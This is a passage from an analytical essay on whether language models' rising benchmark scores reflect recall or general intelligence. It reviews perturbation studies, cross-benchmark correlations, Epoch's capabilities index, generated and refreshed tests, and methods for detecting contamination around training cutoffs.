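The distractor result has a different weakness, because some of the "irrelevant" details might be relevant. If a problem asks how many apples Ana picked, it doesn't matter that five of them were small, but if five were rotten, a sensible person might wonder whether to count them. In March 2026, a rerun with newly written distractors produced losses similar to the original ones. After a second model screened out the ambiguous distractors, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two points, which could be due to chance. However, the screen passed only 117 of 945 distractors, and it may have removed some that were fair but difficult.

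### Rewording, typos and order in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made many small changes to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA. The table gives the points each model lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar noise | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
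| Stray characters around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The rewording row matters most for premise 3, because a model that had memorized the text of a question should do worse when the text changes. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost nearly six points, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with very little reasoning, so it could probably do better. The small losses call for some caution because GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and models may find another model's wording easier than a person's. Also, a model that has trained on the same problem in several wordings should cope well with one more, so rewording can't detect the near-copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

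Typos still lower models' scores, but this is poor evidence of recall, because typos make any question harder to read, including one the model has never seen. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters in GSM8K problems cut GPT-4o's score from 90% to 70%, even when the model reasoned step by step.

The same is true of some order effects. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that shuffling the clauses of a logic problem significantly lowered accuracy, even though their order doesn't affect the logic. A program generated these problems, so the models are unlikely to have memorized them.

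Other recent results favor the models:

- In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to predict what 684 programs would do, with the original inputs and with altered ones. GPT-5.2 reached 99%, and four models did better on the altered inputs.
- Ramanujan Machine, a mathematics project, altered problems in symbolic mathematics and found frontier models resilient enough to suggest a possible "phase transition" in how they generalize.
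- ICLR Blogposts, who otherwise press the case against static tests, accept that rewording alone no longer troubles advanced models. Models do equally well whether a problem is about a card game or an operating system, as long as the logic is the same.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a more worrying weakness. Four models held up fairly well as the changes to school mathematics problems became more severe, but almost always failed when a problem rested on an impossible premise. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the original problems and 65% overall at the level that included impossible ones. A model that calculates an answer to an impossible problem may well be following a familiar procedure without checking that it applies, which is closer to what critics mean by recall than an error caused by a typo is.

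### How consistent should we expect a model to be?

Rossiello and Subramaniam regard fragility as incompatible with robust understanding. By that standard, people often lack robust understanding too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer to reworded survey questions about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so every time. Reversing the answer options on a question about interest in politics changed the share of people choosing one option by 4.4 percentage points. These results concern opinions, however, and a person can waver on an opinion without being bad at reasoning.

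*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) is more relevant. It tested people on everyday reasoning, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he faces it and then turns right. When people saw the same problems a second time, their answers were only moderately consistent with their first ones. Giving people and models the same reworded exam questions would be even more informative.

Fragility also seems to fade as a model masters a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions from six datasets, presenting each question in 24 ways that varied features such as the wording and worked examples. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. If errors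 at that accuracy had occurred independently across the 24 versions, the models would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%. Across all models and datasets, accuracy accounted for 92% of the variation in consistency.

If this is right, fragility on a hard test is mostly a sign that the model hasn't mastered the material, and it should shrink as scores rise. Fragility can still vary between models with similar scores, though. Two OpenAI models differed by one point in accuracy on a reading test, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%.

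### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam grew out of mistakes that people had shared on social media. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions of the same types, in 136 families. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models fall from at least 96% on a single try to 86% when consistency is required.

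These results bear on premise 3 because the questions were new, so the models can't have scored 96% by recalling the answers. The five best models scored 100% when Kelly and colleagues gave them credit for succeeding within four tries, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time. The best model, which Faisal (2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, was consistently right on 92.4% of families. Some smaller, cheaper models did far worse, with the lowest at 18.6%.

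The exam makes models look less reliable than they would on a random set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would seem absurd to people.

Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text questions. This looks more like difficulty interpreting images than reliance on memorized answers. The exam is therefore good evidence that frontier models are unreliable at some simple tasks, but it does little to show that their scores on other tests come from recall.

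### Premise 4: general intelligence shows itself on new problems

Chollet would accept this premise, since his definition of intelligence excludes skill that comes from extra training data. Under the ten-ability definition, the premise is only partly true, because general knowledge is one of the abilities scored.

Knowledge is also part of being competent. A doctor who remembers that two drugs interact is more useful than one who has to work it out, and most new problems are easier for someone who knows a lot about the field. Spiesberger and colleagues raise a version of this objection to their own work: if developers can bring nearly every common task into the training data, models may be useful even if their generalization is mostly shallow. I think this is a good reply if the question is whether models are useful, but it doesn't help much in judging how they will cope with a task nobody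 prepared them for.

ICLR Blogposts also argues that no finite test can measure an ability to solve an unlimited number of tasks. That seems too strong, since a poll of 1,000 well-chosen people can tell us about millions of voters. The problem with static knowledge tests is their narrow range. They consist mostly of exam questions with short, checkable answers, and adding more of the same would not widen that range.

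### Which premises hold for frontier models

Premise 1 probably holds for most well-known public tests, although only the developers can check. Premise 2 clearly holds for some small models. For frontier models, the measured gain on school mathematics was close to zero by 2024, and the gain on hard exams is unknown.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Frontier models now solve new problems of familiar kinds about as well as old ones, and most of their remaining fragility involves noisy text, images or impossible premises. Kelly and colleagues also cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics that had no finished answer in any model's training data. The premise could still be true of gains from heavy practice on one type of question, which neither GSM1k nor reworded questions can detect.

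Premise 4 depends on the definition of general intelligence, but even if we accept it fully, the premises don't show that rising scores are mostly recall. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a rise on a public test probably overstates a frontier model's progress, by an amount that outsiders can't yet measure.

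## The general factor and the case for static tests

A test can be useful without directly measuring the ability people care about. Doctors use thermometers to look for infections, although a thermometer only measures temperature. Similarly, a knowledge test could be a good indicator of general intelligence even if every question on it called for recall. This defense works only if models that score higher on the test also do better at other tasks, including tasks that look nothing like an exam.

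In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he suggested that a single general intelligence lay behind all of them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one statistical dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores and strongly predicts how they do in education and at work. Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly.

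### Four models and three tests

Suppose four models take three tests and get these scores:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 50 |

The correlation between two tests runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the same models do well on both. The models' knowledge scores differ from the test's average by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and their mathematics scores differ from that test's average by −30, 10, −10 and 30. Multiplying the two differences for each model and adding the results gives 450 − 50 − 50 + 450 = 800. The correlation is this total divided by the largest total that differences of this size could produce. That maximum is the square root of 500 × 2,000 (the sums of the squared differences), or 1,000, so the correlation is 0.8.

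The same steps for the other pairs complete the correlation matrix:

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Programming | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, among those whose squared weights add up to 1. We first rescale the three tests so that each has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The best weights are then 0.64 for knowledge and 0.54 for each of the other two tests. On this component, A scores −2.3, B −0.3, C 0.8 and D 1.8. These four scores have a variance of 2.35, so the first component accounts for 2.35 ÷ 3, or 78%, of the total variance.

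Ranking the models by their knowledge scores alone gives the same order as ranking them by the component. That order also matches the rankings on mathematics and on programming, except for one pair of models on each.

The percentage of variance explained by the first component depends partly on the number of tests. With three uncorrelated tests, the first component would still explain a third of the variance, and with five, a fifth. A high percentage is therefore stronger evidence of a general factor when it comes from dozens of tests.

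### The same pattern in real scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gathered the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five of its main tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and the five tests had almost equal weights in it. When the study randomly shuffled each test's scores among the models, the first component accounted for 41% or less of the variance in 95% of the shuffles.

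A much larger sample gave a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten tests from Artificial Analysis. Unlike principal components, factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from the noise in each one. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every test was strongly related to it. Haznitrama and colleagues see this as a weakness of current benchmarks, since ten tests that measure much the same thing are partly redundant. But the redundancy also supports the case for static tests, because one good test can stand in for several others.

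Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If abilities roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one test will also score higher on another about three times in four.

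Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looks for the first component, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The component accounts for about half the variance in a much larger and more varied set of tests than the five above. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, 0.30. Balrog, in which models play games, has 0.27, and SWE-bench Verified, in which they fix bugs in real software, has 0.23. This is some of the best evidence in the case for static tests, because it connects a fixed multiple-choice science exam with tasks where the model has to act. However, few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the component look stronger than it is.

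### Epoch's capabilities index

If most benchmarks measure roughly the same thing, it makes sense to combine them. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

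expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (Chollet's first set of visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

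Epoch estimates all these numbers together from benchmark scores alone, not from the models' size or release date. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as the scores of other models link their tests, and it remains usable after an old test saturates.

It is less clear what the index measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls it a propensity to score highly across benchmarks, and argues that this could be a distorted reflection of capability. One way to find out is to check whether performance on fixed questions predicts success at work outside the usual kind of benchmark.

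### From quiz questions to laboratory work

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They gave three models research tasks in eight areas of science. In one area, the model had to identify unknown metal ions by adding reagents to a simulated solution and watching for color changes. In another, it had to work out a hidden network of resistors from a series of measurements. Each model worked in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and passes its commands to the tools). There were more than 25,000 runs in all.

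The models also answered fixed questions about each area, with separate sets for knowledge and reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues used the answers to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each area, then predicted its success at the research tasks from these estimates. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of harness for 1.5%. Most of the rest came from differences in task difficulty.

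So a few dozen fixed questions helped predict success at long interactive tasks. But most of the predictive power came from the reasoning questions, since knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%, only about four points more than reasoning alone. The exact split is uncertain because the two abilities tended to rise together. In the atomic force microscope area, all three models got 88% of the knowledge questions right. But in one of the harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all of the easiest microscope tasks, GPT-4o completed 60%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, completed none.

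The 1.5% figure for the harness mostly leaves out the effect of a harness suiting one model better than another, because the statistical model behind it has no term for that. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, failed every surface-construction task in one harness and completed every one in the other.

With only three models, reasoning ability is also hard to separate from the other differences between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Scientists wrote the questions specifically for these tasks, so the questions should predict success better than a general exam like MMLU would.

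The models could succeed without reasoning like scientists. In 68% of the runs analyzed, they ignored evidence they had gathered, and they revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. The better models had more knowledge and carried out procedures more accurately, but their reasoning had much the same structure as that of the weaker models. A fixed test can therefore predict whether a model will get a result without showing that its reasoning is sound.

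### Release date, size and family

Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Release date could similarly create correlations between language models' test scores. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will rank a 2025 model above one from 2020.

To correct for this, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analyzed how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't create it, since models that score above the trend on one test tend to do so on the others.

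Model size is a second possible explanation for the general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from the test BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after a correction for the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. At a correlation of 0.48, whichever of two models does better on one task also does better on another about two-thirds of the time.

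Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. A standard factor analysis of the 19 tasks found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When Kearns added size to the analysis and replaced its straight-line relationships with S-shaped ones, it found two large factors instead, which accounted for 41% and 36%. However, the S-shaped version without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. The change of curve seems to have split the factor, so this is weak evidence that the general factor reflects size.

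But another of Kearns's results supports the defense. For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the task to learn how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. These predictions were more accurate than those from model size alone on every task, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 3.56. Scores on the other tasks evidently provide information about a model beyond its size.

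It is also debatable whether we should correct for size at all. If making a model larger improves all its abilities, a test that tracks size is a good guide to progress as long as that progress comes from building larger models. It would be less reliable for a small model that improved through better training.

The relatedness of models is harder to correct for. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of one another, and even unrelated ones learn from much the same web text. Counting thousands of related models as if they were independent can make a correlation look far more certain than it is. As Kearns recounts, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard and cut them to 591 to remove redundant ones. They still found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance, but called it general achievement rather than intelligence.

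### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. A knowledge test would track the other abilities in both worlds, but in the contingent world only while developers kept working on all of them at once.

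Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability if each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of these skills. A model that has learned more of them would do better on most tests, although nothing inside it corresponds to the factor.

Epoch's second component is some evidence for the contingent world. It contrasts tasks where a model acts on a computer with tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

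*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialized. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released in the following six months. For the period after that, the paper reports 64%, based on only four models and a set of four tests. With samples this small, the decline could easily be due to chance.

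When the paper removes the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests become negative, and the average is −0.24. Removing the component forces what remains of the scores to cancel out across tests, and with five equally weighted tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. MATH still correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), which suggests narrower abilities beneath the general one.

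The correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval was only 0.04, which seems to weaken the case for static tests considerably. The paper takes it as a sign that hard general knowledge and programming are nearly independent. But the figure comes from a small set of models, all recent enough to have taken MMLU-Pro, and recent models tend to score high on HumanEval. When scores bunch near the top of one test, they vary too little to show much of a relationship with scores on another. Across a wider range of models, MMLU and HumanEval had almost identical weights on the first component.

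Someone choosing between the current leading models has the same problem. A knowledge test separates a strong model from a weak one quite reliably, but the top few models differ so little that their order on one test may be almost useless for predicting their order on another.

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with one that found a single general factor. It attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few of the relevant abilities.

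Even a very strong general factor among models would not show that they think as people do. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and a small group of people a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens. People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had the full history of moves, but many still made impossible or repeated moves, especially when they had to read the boxes from a picture. Across the study's tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro resembled people in which test versions were harder for them. For the other eight, the resemblance was close to zero or negative.

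### What happens when developers train for the test

The correlations above depend on how developers trained the models, and they may not hold if developers start training for the test. Suppose the developer of model A, the weakest of the four in the worked example, trains it on knowledge questions until its knowledge score rises from 60 to 95, now the highest of the four. Its mathematics and programming scores do not change. The correlation between knowledge and each of the other tests then falls from 0.8 to −0.29.

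In a database of several hundred models, one model drilled on a test would hardly change the correlation, but its own score would be just as misleading. A high correlation across models therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular model's score is reliable, especially if its developer had a reason to raise that score.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its index will overestimate models whose developers optimize for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Combining many tests helps, because optimizing for 41 benchmarks takes more work than optimizing for one. It also gives developers more reason to raise their scores by really improving their models, unless they can obtain suitable training data for all 41.

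### Near zero on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the models that led the knowledge tests scored near zero on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This seems to refute the case for static tests, since a good indicator of general intelligence should have at least partly predicted these low scores.

The zeros provide little evidence about whether knowledge scores rank models correctly, because measuring a correlation requires variation and there was almost none. They are also consistent with a single scale of capability. For example, Epoch's formula predicts that a model with a capability of 150 would score 72% on the original ARC-AGI but about 0.5% on a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.21.

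The zeros do show that a high knowledge score does not guarantee even modest success on a new kind of task. They also make it hard to put people and models on the same scale. Most people would fail nearly every question on HLE but can learn to play the games, while the leading models of March 2026 showed the opposite pattern. HLE is therefore harder than the games for people but easier for models. Whatever the general factor in models is, it was not enough for a task that people manage with ordinary general intelligence.

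Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The 0.87 figure comes from just six models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. If the pattern holds in larger samples, a high average on standard tests doesn't show that a model can reason abstractly about images.

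Later scores on ARC-AGI-3 can provide more evidence about the general factor than the first scores of zero did. A single underlying ability becomes more plausible if models improve at the games roughly in the order of their capabilities index, without special training on similar games, while the contingent explanation becomes more plausible if the gains go mainly to models whose developers trained them on such games.

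## Questions generated, refreshed or selected for each test

If a public test overstates a model's progress by an unknown amount, an obvious remedy is to ask questions the model can't have seen. Testers can generate questions from a template, replace old questions with ones written after the model was trained, or choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. All three methods keep the exam format of a question, an answer and a mark.

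### Filling in a template

A template is a question with blanks. For example: a tank holds V liters of water and loses r liters a minute, so how much is left after t minutes? A program turns this into a test item in four steps:

1. It draws a value for each blank from a range set by the author, say V = 300, r = 12 and t = 10.
2. It checks the values against the author's rules. Here r × t has to be smaller than V, or the tank would end up holding less than nothing.
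3. It puts the values into the text.
4. It puts the same values into the formula V − r × t, which gives the answer, 180.

If V can be any multiple of 10 from 100 to 500, r any whole number from 2 to 20 and t any whole number from 3 to 15, there are about 10,000 combinations, minus those that break the rule. Memorizing the answer to one version does not help with the next. But if the author forgets the rule in step 2, the program will keep producing absurd questions with absurd answers in the key.

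*Dynamic Intelligence Assessment* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) presents DIA-Bench, a test built from 150 question templates, 50 in mathematics and 100 in computer science and cybersecurity. The tasks range from finding the next prime number to recovering a secret key from a compiled program. Each of the 25 models tested got 750 questions, five versions of each template.

A model earned one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and got zero if it replied that it didn't know. The Reliability Score is the total divided by five. The Confidence Index is the share of templates on which a model got all five versions right, so despite its name it measures consistency.

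Getting all five right is a demanding standard. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five right only 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. To get all five right on 90% of templates, it would have to be right about 98% of the time.

ChatGPT-4o, the only model that could run code, answered 56% of the questions correctly. It got all five versions right on 58 templates (39%), some on 52 and none on 40, so it got at least one version right on 73% of templates. If its correct answers had been spread evenly, it would have got all five right on about 5% of templates and at least one right on 98%. More than half of the questions it missed came from templates where it got every version wrong, which the average score alone doesn't show.

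Tihanyi and colleagues concluded that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model without tools, was more reliable than ChatGPT-4o, because its Reliability Score was −26.6 and ChatGPT-4o's was −64. But −64 is ChatGPT-4o's total before division by five. Its correct score is −12.8, the best of all 25 models. However, o1-mini lost points on 52 questions that it tried to skip, because it wrote "I do not know" in the wrong format. Counting those answers as skips would raise its score to −5.8, above ChatGPT-4o's, so the ranking of the two models depends on a formatting rule.

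Some templates also test something other than intelligence. One asks for the SHA3-256 hash of a message, a digital fingerprint that is practically impossible to compute without running code. Models without tools should have skipped such questions, but few did. GPT-4o without tools skipped only three mathematics questions, compared with 67 on computing and security. The failure to skip is good evidence of poor self-assessment, but the wrong answers mostly show that the model lacked tools.

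A deeper flaw of templates is that a new item need not pose a new problem. Every version of the tank question takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and a model that has practiced on enough of them will score 100% whatever the numbers are. Developers can even use the generator to produce the practice items, and they already train models on homemade puzzles resembling those of ARC-AGI. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) similarly complained that when tests only swap the numbers in old problems, the new items stay very close to the training data and never get harder.

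### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

A generator can also make items harder on purpose. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with 36 types of grid puzzle modeled on ARC-AGI. The model sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle type has one program that generates the starting grid and another that solves it. Variables such as the distance an object moves or the number of steps in a plan set the difficulty.

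The puzzles fall into four levels, based on a scheme by the psychologist Ricardo Primi. The average scores of four of the models were:

| Model | Size, number and shape | Movement and symmetry | Sorting and planning | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59% | 58% | 44% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| o1 | 62% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 10% | 8% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that models remain far from true fluid intelligence. The collapse at the top level is hard to interpret, though, because those puzzles involve gravity, reflection and thermal expansion. A model could fail them because it can't find abstract rules or because it doesn't recognize the physics in a grid of numbers. The lower levels also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. For example, o1 solved 93% of the second-level rotation puzzles but only 60% of the first-level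 counting puzzles.

The generator is more informative when it changes one thing at a time. Claude 3.7 solved 95% of the puzzles in which an object moves down but only 48% of those in which it moves left. To a person these are the same puzzle, so Claude 3.7 had evidently not learned "move the object" as a general rule. The smaller o1-mini did better on left (54%) than on down (34%). All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

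### Recombined textbook statements

Knowledge tests can use generators too. For *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 21,525 statements from 62 university textbooks and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, write a false counterpart for nearly all of them. For each question, a program draws eight to ten statements and offers four to eight options, each naming a combination of two to four statements. The model being tested must pick the option whose statements are correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest of more than 50 models, at 62%.

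Memorizing earlier questions helps little, because the statements can be combined in an enormous number of ways. But a model that had learned which of the 43,019 statements were true could answer every question the program generates. That is fine for a knowledge test, which is meant to measure whether a model knows the statements, but the new combinations still test the same knowledge.

Liang and colleagues say that the questions test joint understanding of many statements, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 69% when it judged statements one at a time and 49% on the full questions. Much of this drop comes from the odds of guessing correctly, which are 50% for a true-or-false judgment and about 18% for a full question. DeepSeek-R1 was 39% of the way from chance to a perfect score on single statements and 38% of the way on full questions, so correcting for guessing removes nearly all of the drop. Two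 weaker models still did worse on the full questions after the same correction, so combining statements may be an extra difficulty for them.

The answer key may also contain errors, because the annotators checked that each statement was complete and properly formatted, but not whether it was true. If 3% of the labels were wrong (an invented figure), about a quarter of questions with nine statements would contain at least one mislabeled statement.

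Liang and colleagues tested whether the choice of statements affects the results by generating five sets of questions and comparing three models on them. The models ranked in the same order on every set, but they were roughly ten points apart. DeepSeek-R1's score varied by 2.5 points between sets, while GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 points in the main results, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed the top two.

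### Questions built from a model's mistakes

*STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions from ones a model has failed. It starts with the 449 questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong out of 4,100 from older tests. For each one, GPT-5.2 identified the step where the reasoning went wrong and the feature of the question that triggered the mistake. In one case, a table listed some prices per month and others per year, and the model compared them without converting. The program then generates a new table about fictional products that mixes monthly and yearly prices in the same way. Two more checks by language models remove ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

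This produced 1,929 questions. Human reviewers judged 98.5% of a sample answerable and found that 94% contained the intended difficulty. That share fell to 48% when the team left out the analysis of the mistake, so the analysis seems to help keep the intended difficulty in the new questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 46%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34%.

Those two scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro is the better model, because the questions target GPT-5.2's weaknesses, much as HLE's organizers kept only questions that certain models had failed. The set is also less varied than its size suggests, because when GPT-5.2 failed for lack of a fact, the program wrote new questions that depend on the same fact. The 468 text questions of this kind come from only 78 failures, so a model that knows one of the missing facts gains an advantage on about six questions. Chen and colleagues offer the method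 as a way to find what to fix, and it suits that purpose better than ranking models.

### New questions every month

Testers can take questions from recent material instead of inventing them. LiveBench, which White and colleagues launched in 2024, uses new mathematics competitions, news articles, film synopses and research abstracts. One task is to correct the typos in a recent abstract, and another is to reorder the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis. A program can check the answer to every question. The test has about 1,000 questions, and each update was meant to replace a sixth of them, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks. The organizers keep the newest questions private for a month.

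When LiveBench appeared, no model scored above 65%. It is still in use. *Position* (2026), a paper on how well leaderboards support claims of progress, analyzes LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 tasks.

The rankings before and after each of the first two updates were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.997. White and colleagues present this as a sign of consistency, but each update kept about nine-tenths of the questions, so the rankings were unlikely to change much.

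*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does the same for programming. It collects problems from the regular contests on three websites and records the date of each. This lets researchers score a model using only problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Some models that had scored well on older tests did poorly on this one. A small DeepSeek model solved 60% of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval but only 26% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. The leading commercial models did about equally well on both.

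But a refreshed test needs continued updates to stay ahead of the training data, and without them LiveCodeBench has in effect become static. According to systems-analysis.ru, the problems in its latest release as of July 2026 end in April 2025, so a model trained since then could have seen all of them. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.5% and notes that the company no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated.

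Regular updates stop a model from scoring points with memorized answers, but they don't change the kinds of questions the designers chose. For example, correcting the typos in this month's abstract takes the same skill as correcting them in last month's. New contest problems are arguably more novel, since the problem setters try to surprise strong contestants, but they are still short, self-contained puzzles with checkable answers.

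### Before and after the training cutoff

Questions with known publication dates can also reveal possible contamination. GPT-4o, for example, scored lower on LiveCodeBench problems published after its cutoff. Jain and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode published in May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month in which DeepSeek began releasing its models. Its scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the contamination was specific to LeetCode. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models had no such drop.

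*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for any increase in the difficulty of later contests by using control models whose training ended after the newest problem appeared. The controls could have seen every problem, so any change in their scores around the target model's cutoff should reflect the problems' difficulty. If the target falls from 50% to 35% and the controls fall from 60% to 52%, harder problems account for 8 of the target's 15-point drop, and the other 7 points are the estimated effect of leaked answers.

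With this correction, the evidence against a later DeepSeek model, the March 2025 version of V3, is weak. The estimated effect was 5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The researchers found larger gaps when they put the dividing line in April or May 2024, although the model's cutoff was in July. They suggest that solutions from that spring may have leaked, but don't claim to have detected a leak. The correction also assumes that harder problems lower every model's score by about the same number of points, which is doubtful when the controls are much stronger than the target.

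Another clue is how widely a problem has spread online. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on programming problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only for problems from before the training cutoff. Harder contests alone would not produce that pattern.

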